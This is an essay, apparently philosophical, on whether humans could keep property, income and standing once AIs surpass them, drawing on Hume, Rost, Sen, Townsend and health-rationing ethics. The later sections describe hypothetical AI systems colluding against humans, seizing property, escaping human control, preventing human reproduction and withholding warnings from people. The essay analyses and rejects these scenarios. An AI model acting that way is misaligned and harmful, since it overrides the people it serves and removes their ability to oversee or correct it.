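Human retirees are also protected because almost every worker expects to retire one day, and so has a reason to want retirees treated well. If AIs could own property and expected newer models to overtake them, they might want a rule that protects whoever has been overtaken, and the same rule could protect people.

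Retirees can also lose much without anyone attacking them. A pension is a claim on what other people will produce, and a government can reduce its value by raising the pension age or letting prices rise faster than payments. Such changes alarm other groups less than a massacre would, so fear of being next gives those groups less reason to oppose them.

### Hume's powerless creatures

The philosopher David Hume thought that people have rules of justice, including rules about property, because these rules are useful to them. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined people living among creatures that could reason but were too weak to resist. In his view, we would owe them "gentle usage" out of humanity, but we would not owe them justice, and they could have no property that we had to respect, because "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their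 possessions".

Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, points out that Hume added a condition for justice in the *Enquiry*, a rough equality of power, so that each side can make the other feel the effects of its resentment. In his earlier *Treatise*, justice required only that goods were moderately scarce and people moderately selfish.

If Hume is right, Hanson's retirees would keep their flats and pensions only for as long as the AIs allowed it, once people could no longer retaliate. They would again depend on kindness, which Hanson's scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

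Hume didn't think people could count on that kindness either. He says Europeans felt so superior to American Indians that they threw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity. This is a hard case for Hanson because the settlers needed property law and enforced it among themselves, but didn't extend it to the weaker people whose land they took. He could answer that settlers and Indians were largely separate peoples, and that he expects violence between such groups.

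Hume's other example is women. He thought men could keep women in slavery if they stuck together, but that women's charm usually broke up the alliance. This is a version of Hanson's point that a group is harder to oppress when its members are integrated with their would-be oppressors. But integration may prevent a massacre without protecting a group's property. English wives could hardly have been better integrated with men, yet Parliament did not give married women a general right to own property separately until 1882.

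Hume's view is hard to accept as an account of what the strong *owe* the weak. Suppose a nurse empties the bank account of a paralysed man who has no relatives. He can't make her feel the effects of his resentment, but she has still stolen from him, and being gentle about it would be no defence. If AIs can owe anyone anything, they could wrong people in the same way.

Hume's claim is more worrying as a prediction of what the strong will *do*. Baier's partial reply is that although children don't make the laws, adults can make laws that give children rights. She thinks the most charitable reading of Hume is that the weak can't depend on being given such rights.

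The paralysed man has some protection from thieving nurses, because the bank, the police and the other customers all have their own reasons to want such nurses in prison. Similarly, an AI tempted to rob a human might hold back because other AIs would punish it. The best reply to Hume on Hanson's behalf is that somebody must be able to make a thief feel the effects of resentment, but it need not be the victim.

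The reply works only where robbing people would threaten AIs as well. Suppose people and AIs own bonds in the same company, whose register doesn't record which owners are human. A court that let the company stop paying humans would first have to find out who they were, and any AI that had bought its bonds from a human might start to worry. A special fund for humans would be easier to take away, even though it sounds kinder, because a court could cancel it without alarming any AI.

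### Security without control

Rost (2026) raises a similar difficulty about government in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Rost argues that political theorists have always assumed that rulers and ruled think at roughly comparable levels. To test what happens without that assumption, Rost imagines a superintelligent AI with a limited public job, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. The AI is trying to do its job, and people have the legal power to suspend or dissolve it.

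One of Rost's tests comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as *non-domination*. A person is free in this sense if nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere arbitrarily in her life. A tenant whose kindly landlord could evict her on a whim is not free, even if he never does. Parliament can fix this by banning evictions without good cause. But Rost argues that if an AI's power comes from the gap in ability itself, no institutional reform will remove it. It is not clear what human control of such an AI would mean, so Rost thinks the problem calls for new theory rather than better institutions.

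Rost also argues that safeguards that normally back one another up would fail together. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but politicians can still question its governor and eventually appoint a new one, because they can judge how well the bank is doing. People who couldn't judge an AI's work would struggle to follow its explanations, ask it the right questions, and know when to replace it.

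Hanson's richer neighbours don't have to govern anyone, and theft is often easier to recognise than bad monetary policy. A retiree who comes home to find the locks changed knows something is wrong. But Rost describes how legislatures that saw an AI do one job well might lawfully keep giving it others. Somebody has to run the courts, and if AIs ended up as the judges, people would have the problem Rost describes, even if the change had been gradual and peaceful. People could also lose money through contracts too complicated for them to follow, without noticing a theft.

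Hanson's best reply rests on his assumption that there will be many AIs. Rost considers only one, but acknowledges that several AIs with different aims, checking one another, would change the analysis, particularly on non-domination. An ordinary woman is no match for her bank's lawyers, but she can hire her own lawyer, complain to a regulator or move her money to a competitor. With many AIs, she could ask one to check a contract another had written. She wouldn't need to be as clever as either, provided they were independent of each other and she could see how their earlier advice had turned out.

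This would make her safer, but it wouldn't make her free in Pettit's sense, because she would have no control over the AIs' rivalry. If the AIs all agreed to act at her expense, she couldn't stop them. A foreigner who retires to Spain without a vote in national elections is in a milder version of this position. She may live there securely for 30 years, but she has no say if the country changes its laws. Plenty of people accept this, but they can usually go home if it turns out badly, and humanity couldn't.

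### Outbid by the neighbours

Even if nobody steals from her, a retiree may no longer be able to afford to live where she does. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson gives the example of homes with a sea view. There are only so many of these, so richer neighbours who like the sea will push up the price. He points out that she would do better if her neighbours had different tastes, because she could keep her sea view if they all wanted to look at mountains.

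Hanson thinks being outbid is a limited danger. For many things, he writes, it matters how much people earn, not how much they earn compared with others. Modest savings and secure property rights could support many descendants. But he also mentions what happened when cars replaced horses. People who liked working with horses could expect lower wages, while most of the horses, which had no savings, could no longer earn enough to cover their keep.

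AIs may not care about the sea, and their tastes could differ from ours in almost everything else, but they need electricity and land for their machines. People can't do without energy and land either.

Suppose a retiree has a pension of 100 a year and spends 40 on rent, 20 on energy and 40 on everything else. The table shows two ways her costs might change as her neighbours get richer. The numbers are invented.

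| | Now | AIs bid up land and energy | AIs mainly make things cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Energy | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Everything else | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 140 | 70 |
| Left from a pension of 100 | 0 | −40 | 30 |

In both cases her pension stays the same and AI halves the price of everything except land and energy. If the AIs bid up land and energy, she ends up 40 short. Her rent and energy alone cost 120, so she couldn't pay for them even if everything else were free. If the AIs mainly make things cheaper, she can still buy everything she bought before and have 30 left over, even if her neighbours are a thousand times richer than she is.

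If everything else falls to half price, she is better off on this budget as long as land and energy prices rise by less than a third. A rise of a third would take her spending on them from 60 to 80, leaving 20, which is exactly what the rest would cost.

What she owns also matters, because AI's demand for land and energy helps people who own them and hurts people who have to buy them. Suppose she owns her flat, pays no rent and has a pension of 60, of which she now spends 20 on energy and 40 on everything else. If the AIs bid up land and energy, she will spend 40 on energy and have 20 left for everything else. Her pension will still cover her costs, and her flat will be worth a good deal more. She would do better still if she also owned shares in a power company.

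Many people own neither land nor shares. Humanity could therefore look like a comfortable retiree on average while billions of people were in the tenant's position. Property law would protect the tenant's pension from thieves, but it wouldn't stop her landlord from letting the flat to someone who could pay 80.

### Sen, Townsend and what counts as poor

The tenant who is 40 short and the woman who loses her sea view have both been outbid, but Sen's lecture on poverty gives a good reason to treat them differently. He argues that poverty is absolute in terms of what people are able to *do*, although it is often relative in terms of the goods they need to do it. A bicycle improves a person's standard of living by letting her get about, which it can't do if she is too disabled to ride it. The woman without a sea view can still do almost everything she did before. The tenant can't keep both her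 home and her heating, so she is poor in the absolute sense, even though her income hasn't changed and she is behind only because others got richer.

Rich neighbours can make life harder without raising any prices. Sen notes that where most households have freezers, food shops may change in ways that make it hard to manage without one. If most customers were machines that ordered by the tonne, the shop that sells single loaves might close. Sen adds that old or disabled people may need considerably more money than others to get about and take part in their community. The same pension can therefore give a frail woman less freedom than a healthy one.

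Adam Smith's labourer would have felt ashamed without a linen shirt, but that kind of shame is less of a worry here because people may not be ashamed of owning less than a machine does. They would more likely be ashamed of owning less than other people, such as those who had got rich from shares in AI companies, so this kind of poverty would depend on inequality among humans.

Peter Townsend, a British sociologist who had earlier studied old people's families in East London, thought poverty was entirely relative. He defined it as lacking the diet, amenities and activities that are customary in one's society, and he was the first to propose a poverty line at a fixed percentage of average income. Sen objected that, on a purely relative view, gains that everyone shares would hardly reduce poverty, and a famine like the Dutch "hunger winter" of 1944–45 would hardly increase it if everyone got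 poorer together.

Townsend (1985) replied to Sen in *A sociological approach to the measurement of poverty*. His main argument, quoted by Dunn (2023) in *Necessities Laid Bare*, is that society, and especially the state, is "manufacturing" needs while also deciding who gets the resources to meet them. According to Boltvinik, in *Peter Townsend y el rumbo de la investigación sobre pobreza*, Townsend considered even hunger to be relative and social, and feared that Sen's approach would encourage rich countries to think their meagre benefits were enough for the poor.

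This fear is reasonable in the case of AI. If the companies that own the machines made it impossible to see a doctor or rent a room without an expensive AI agent, people would need the agent, and a fair account of poverty would have to include it. The companies might still point out that everyone has food, heating and a screen, and conclude that nobody is poor.

A purely relative standard, though, would be a nearly useless measure alongside AI. Dunn traces this standard to Wilhelm Schulz, whom Karl Marx quoted. Schulz imagined a worker whose pay stays the same for ten years while his country's output per person grows by a third, and called him "poorer by a third". Dunn suggests Schulz meant a quarter, since pay that once equalled average output would now be 75 percent of it. If output per person grew tenfold, our retiree would be 90 percent poorer by this measure, whether she was 40 short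 or had 30 to spare.

Most people don't think of poverty this way either. Dunn reviewed surveys from various countries that asked people what they considered necessities. People in richer countries expected more, but their lists didn't grow in proportion to national income. When Britain's median income rose by more than a quarter between two of the surveys, the only items that a majority newly considered necessities were a telephone and an outfit for special occasions. Even Boltvinik, who greatly admired Townsend, thinks it is a mistake to raise the poverty line in step with average income, because incomes can rise without changing how people customarily live. That would be especially likely if most of the new income went to AIs.

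So Sen offers the better test for Hanson's retirees. Their neighbours' wealth matters mainly if it reduces what they can do. The test is demanding because Sen counts taking part in the life of the community among the things people must be able to do. Mark Peacock points out that Sen's approach allows for the "affluent poor". A retiree might be one of them if she had a large pension and law-abiding neighbours, but lived in a town where machines made all the decisions too fast for her to join in.

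### When property is better than care

A competent woman with enough to live on is usually better off with property than with a carer. She can spend her pension on whisky or a foolish investment without persuading anyone that it is good for her. If a company's care robot refuses to help until she says please, she can send it back and hire another. If she depends on a carer's kindness, however kind he is, she is in the position of Hume's creatures and has no claim on him if he stops. Property also requires less of AI developers, who would not have to make AIs love people if the AIs had strong enough reasons of their own to obey the law.

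These advantages are of little use to a tenant who is 40 short. A fixed pension is poor protection in an economy that may grow enormously, and a share of total income would be much better. If her pension of 100 had been such a share and total income had grown tenfold, she would receive 1,000 and could easily pay her rent of 140. People could more easily secure such shares while others still need their work, because they would have something to bargain with.

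Some people will need more than property rights. A man with dementia needs someone to manage his money, and even a competent woman may need an adviser she can trust if she can't understand her contracts. Someone who owns nothing gets little from a law against theft. His position is closer to that of Hanson's horses than to the retirees', and he will need a guaranteed income or somebody's care.

Property rights would protect nobody if AIs found they could do without the courts. People could then rely only on the AIs' goodwill, so developers who trust the law still have a reason to try to build AIs that care about people. The AIs wouldn't need to care very much. In the earlier example, the 49 AI groups owned 98,000 between them and people owned 20, so the AIs could have doubled what people had by giving up about 0.02 percent of their wealth.

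## Age limits in health care and norms that assume death is near

A retiree of 90 can spend her savings faster than one of 65, because she has fewer years left to pay for. Her family and doctors may treat her differently for the same reason. Her doctors may offer her comfort instead of a cure, since a gruelling treatment could take up most of the time it added to her life. If a hospital has only one intensive-care bed, many people would give it to a woman of 30 rather than to her. Her children may expect her to hand over the family firm, which she will soon have to leave to someone anyway. Her daughter may give up a job to nurse her, which the daughter could hardly do if she expected the nursing to last forty years.

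These norms apply to the old woman because she is likely to die soon, whether or not she has lost any ability. So they could also apply to humanity if it were near its end, even if it had only fallen behind AI and not declined.

### The fair innings argument

Writers on medical ethics have worked out the norm about scarce treatment in most detail. *Intergenerational Equity*, by the British health economist Williams (1997), explores the idea that everyone is entitled to a "fair innings", a normal span of healthy life, such as the biblical 70 years. On this view, someone who dies at 25 has missed out on her share, while someone of 85 is living on "borrowed time". Williams concludes that fairness requires more discrimination against the old than efficiency alone would.

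The philosopher John Harris had named the argument earlier, but he wanted to use it only as "a counsel of despair". Tsuchiya (2000) writes in *QALYs and ageism* that Harris would apply it when doctors can save only one of two people and only one of them has had a fair innings. Otherwise he would toss a coin between any two patients who want to live.

Williams wanted a rule that could also take account of how much each patient would gain. He measured lives in *QALYs*, or quality-adjusted life years, in which a year of full health counts as one and a year of poor health as less. Oliver (2009), in *An explorative study of "preferred" health care decision rules*, reports that Williams put a fair innings for British men at 61 QALYs. Each QALY a patient gains then gets this weight:

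weight = (F ÷ L)^(1 + r)

F is the fair innings, L is the number of QALYs the patient can expect over a whole life, and r measures how much society dislikes inequality.

Suppose a hospital can save either a woman of 30 who has had 30 QALYs or a man of 75 who has had 68. Without treatment, both will die within days, so L is the number of QALYs each has had so far. If r is zero, her weight is 61 ÷ 30, or about 2.03, and his is 61 ÷ 68, or about 0.90. The table shows whom the hospital would save under each rule, with the weighted gains in brackets.

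| | Each would gain 10 healthy years | She would gain 4 and he would gain 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain the most QALYs | Either | Man |
| Harris's fair innings | Woman | Woman |
| Williams's weights | Woman (20.3 against 9.0) | Man (8.1 against 9.0) |

The 61 cancels out when we compare the two patients, so each year the woman gains counts 68 ÷ 30, or about 2.3, times as much as each year the man gains, whatever society considers a fair innings. If r is 1, the ratio is squared, which makes it about 5.1. She gets the treatment in both cases.

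*Age in the Time of COVID-19* cites a Swedish study in which people were willing, on average, to sacrifice 35 seventy-year-olds to save one thirty-year-old. John Grimley Evans, an Oxford professor of geriatric medicine, distrusts surveys of this kind. In *The rationing debate* (1997), he points out that they rarely offer people the option of tossing a coin. He also doubts that researchers would recommend rationing by skin colour if a survey revealed racial prejudice.

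His main objection is that years are a poor measure of whether someone has had enough of life. He thinks only the person living a life can say when it is complete, which might be at 18 or at 120. If a fair innings meant a fair share of happiness, the health service would have to turn away rich and fortunate people first. Davies (2023), in *Healthcare Priorities*, similarly argues that fairness can't justify giving all old people low priority, because their lives have differed too much, partly as a result of injustice.

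Counting quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) partly meets this objection. A man of 75 who has been in poor health since birth might have had only 40 QALYs, which would give him a weight of about 1.5. But QALYs measure only health, so a healthy man of the same age who had been wrongly imprisoned for forty years would still get low priority.

### Daniels and the stages of a life

Williams (2001), in *How economics could extend the scope of ethical discourse*, imagines the complaint of someone who has paid for health care all his life, needs it for the first time in old age, and learns that he is too old to be a priority. The American philosopher Norman Daniels had already suggested an answer, which is that the same age-based rule gave the patient a better chance of reaching old age.

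*Justice between Age Groups* (Daniels 1983) compares two health services. One refuses several expensive life-extending treatments to everyone over 70, and can therefore afford to develop all of them for younger people. The other ignores age, but can afford only one of the treatments, or has to ration several by lottery. Fewer people would reach old age under the second, though it seems fairer to the old. Someone who had to budget a lifetime's care in advance might well choose the first, and spend what she saved on help at home in her old age.

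Daniels thinks age is different from race and sex. A hospital that refused black patients to treat more white ones would take from some people to benefit others. A hospital that favours the young takes from each person at 80 and gives to the same person at 30, if the rule lasts long enough. Someone who is already 75 when the rule begins loses care in old age without having had the benefit when young.

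The main difficulty is that not everyone passes through every age. Davies, in *Ageing and terminal illness*, discusses the objection that Daniels must assume that everyone will live equally long. A woman with an inherited disease that will kill her at 50 has no selfish reason to save for help at 80. Daniels would have people choose the rules without knowing such facts about themselves. But then they are sharing out care among people with good and bad luck rather than simply planning their own lives, and that is the kind of problem Daniels hoped to avoid. A prudent planner might also set aside almost nothing for the age of 95, since she probably won't reach it, which would leave those who do with almost no care.

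### Humanity has no innings

To apply Harris's rule to humanity, we would need to know its normal life span, but we have no other humanity to compare it with. Even for individuals, the normal life span is uncertain. Farrant (2008) argues in *The fair innings argument and increasing life spans* that a fair innings must rest on a natural life span, and that human beings may not have one if better medicine can keep extending their lives.

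Williams's weights can compare two patients without a normal span, but they shouldn't be applied to the ages of humanity and AI. Humanity is about 200,000 years old and AI is less than a century old, so the weights would give AI the stronger claim to scarce resources such as energy, even though no living person has lived those 200,000 years. A girl born in 2100 will have lived none of them. If AI systems can have lives of their own, a system that has been running for a decade when she is born will already have lived longer than she has.

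Daniels's argument fails for a different reason. People who gave way to AI would get nothing back at another stage of their lives, because they were never AIs and won't become AIs. Daniels makes the same point about people not yet born: "no current generation becomes a future generation". A rule that favoured AI over people would therefore be more like favouring one race over another than like favouring the young. The argument might apply if everybody lived for seventy years in a body and then carried on as a machine, but nobody knows whether that is possible.

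The other norms have similar problems. The American ethicist Daniel Callahan would stop life-saving treatment at the end of a natural life span, which he put between the late seventies and early eighties. Wagland quotes his view in *A Fair Innings or a Complete Life* that medicine should then "be limited to the relief of suffering". Grimley Evans objects that relieving suffering can cost more than curing the patient, as when a woman who has been refused heart surgery spends months in a nursing home with angina. An equivalent policy for humanity might be to treat everyone's pain but stop trying to prevent pandemics that could kill everybody. Nobody would recommend that for a species that might have a long future.

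An old woman who hands over the family firm gives up a few years of control, but humanity would give up all the control that later generations could have had if it followed Moravec's advice to bow out.

Writing about the duty to honour one's parents, Daniels asks, "But how much? And how long?" A daughter can give a great deal of care partly because she knows it won't be for long. An AI that looked after humanity couldn't count on the care ending, so if AIs have interests of their own, they would need an arrangement they could accept indefinitely. The people in their care would need one too, because although a man may put up with a locked door and a strict routine for his last month, that is no reason for a society to put up with them for centuries.

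### Why a species does not grow old

People have long been tempted to think that species age. In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin mentions authors who supposed that a species has "a definite duration", just as an individual has a definite length of life.

A person ages because the body can't replace or repair everything that wears out. But a species replaces its members through births, and a baby doesn't inherit the wear in her grandmother's joints. If people keep having children, humanity could have as many toddlers and twenty-year-olds in a million years as it has now.

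Fossil evidence mostly supports this. In the 1970s the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that a species' risk of extinction doesn't depend on its age, as long as its circumstances stay similar. Žliobaitė (2024), in *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, tested this on fossil mammals and found that it held for species in the six largest groups. She compares the pattern to the length of phone calls and the decay of radioactive atoms, and notes that such patterns are typical of systems with replaceable parts.

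If mammal species last a million years on average and their risk of extinction is constant, then of 1,000 new species, about 500 will remain after 700,000 years, about 250 after 1.4 million, and about 125 after 2.1 million. By contrast, most of 1,000 babies born in a rich country will live to 70, but hardly any will live another 70 years.

One exception is the extinct relatives of humans, which do seem to have aged as species in Žliobaitė's data. But there are few of them, and the pattern weakens when researchers divide the fossils into fewer species, so she thinks it is too early to say whether it is real.

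In *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026) found that older marine genera (groups of related species) were often more likely than younger ones to survive an extinction. They attribute this to fragile genera dying out early, which leaves those that were tough from the start. A model in which each genus had a fixed toughness and varying luck reproduced the pattern well, and letting toughness change with age hardly improved the fit. Some plankton show the opposite pattern, but overall there is little sign that lineages weaken with age.

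### Humanity as a sixteen-year-old

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, compares humanity to an adolescent. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves* (2020), he says that a typical species lasts about a million years and that *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000. In his book *The Precipice*, he scales the million years down to an eighty-year life, which makes humanity sixteen, just old enough to get into serious trouble.

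The comparison is a useful corrective to talk of humanity's dotage, but the result depends on which species we choose.

| Compared with | How long it lasted | Humanity's age in a life of 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| A typical mammal species | 1 million years | 16 years |
| *Homo erectus*, an extinct human relative | Almost 2 million years | About 8 years |
| The horseshoe crab | 450 million years so far | About 13 days |

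Ord gives the horseshoe crab as evidence that a million years isn't an upper limit on how long a species can last. In *The Precipice*, he also describes present-day humanity as an infant compared with the trillions of years it might last if it spread to other worlds.

None of these figures shows how much time is left. *If a typical mammalian species survives for ~1 million years*, an online comment on Ord's book, asks whether a species that has lasted 200,000 years should expect another 800,000 or another million. If its risk of extinction is constant, it should expect another million, as would a species that had already lasted 900,000. By contrast, a woman of 70 can expect fewer remaining years than a girl of 16.

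The average for other mammals also can't show that humanity is safe. If a mammal species lasts a million years on average, its risk of extinction is about 0.01 percent per century. Ord argues from humanity's own record that the risk from natural dangers such as asteroids must be small, because at 1 percent per century the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be less than one in 500 million. But no earlier mammal built nuclear weapons, and Ord puts the risk of extinction or some similarly irreversible disaster this century at about one in six, more than 1,600 times the rate for a typical mammal. His estimate is a judgement that the fossil record can neither support nor refute.

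### Could humanity be dying anyway?

Even if Ord is roughly right, a high risk of death doesn't mean that humanity's life is nearly over. If a sixteen-year-old had a one in six chance of dying this year, her doctors would do everything they could to reduce the risk, rather than offer her comfort instead of a cure, because she would have so much to lose. The danger of extinction is likewise a reason to try harder to prevent it, which is nearly the reverse of what the norms for the dying recommend.

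Falling birth rates are a harder case, because births keep a species young. A population that has few children gets older on average, and one that has none will die out. If each generation were a quarter smaller than the one before, eight billion people would fall to about 450 million after ten generations, or roughly 300 years.

That would be an enormous change, and it could make life difficult for countries with many old people and few workers. But 450 million is still far more people than were alive when farming began. Unlike ageing, the decline could be reversed at any point in those 300 years if people decided to have larger families. So a shrinking humanity isn't dying, unless something keeps people from having children until it is too late.

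### The comfortable last generation

In one outcome the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes, an AI prevents people from reproducing while keeping the last generation modestly comfortable. If the last child were born in 2100, everyone alive in 2180 would be at least 80. An inspector visiting then might find nothing wrong with their care. It would be sensible to offer many of them comfort instead of aggressive treatment, the carers would know that their work was coming to an end, and nobody younger would need the hospital beds.

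The belief that humanity was near its end would have been false in 2100, but the AI would have made it true by acting on it. Good care in 2180 couldn't justify what happened in 2100. This objection doesn't depend on whether people who are never born can be wronged, because millions of people alive in 2100 would have wanted children, and a teacher of 30 would have watched her profession disappear, starting with the youngest classes.

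*A gentle apocalypse*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines people reaching the same end willingly. AI runs the economy and meets everyone's basic needs, then provides friends, games and love affairs so well suited to each person that real people, who have needs of their own, become tiresome. Having a baby comes to seem like a good idea that nobody gets round to. People die out happily, and the essay describes the AI as a child doing all it can for an ageing parent. It argues that the AI they leave behind carries on their values, just as biological children would.

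One of the readers who objected pointed out that many people want children whether or not they have jobs, and that robots that changed nappies might encourage more of them to become parents. The reader also doubted that an AI that understood human values would necessarily share them.

The comparison with a parent is also misleading. A parent will die however well her children look after her, so their care can only make her death easier, whereas in this story people die out because of the care. A closer comparison is a son who keeps his healthy mother of 40 so comfortable and well entertained that she never sees a doctor, and then takes credit for her peaceful death. The essay even asks whether it would matter if the machines took over violently, since children who murder their parents still continue the family line. Another reader replied that by this reasoning no genocide in history had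 mattered.

The essay's better defence is that nobody forces anyone to remain childless. An adult who doesn't want children wrongs no one by not having them, and an AI that pressed people into parenthood would be much worse than one that entertained them. But each person may choose not to have children on the assumption that others will. The essay also suggests that people might ask their AI for convincing blog posts about why it isn't so bad if robots take over. An AI that wrote these posts would be helping people feel better about a decision they had never made together.

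This dependence could also become irreversible without anyone noticing. If births stopped, people would have about 45 years to change their minds before the youngest women were too old to have children. Frozen eggs and embryos might extend the deadline if someone was still young enough to bring up a child. A good carer would warn people while most of them could still act, but an AI that thought of humanity as a dying parent might keep quiet to avoid upsetting people.
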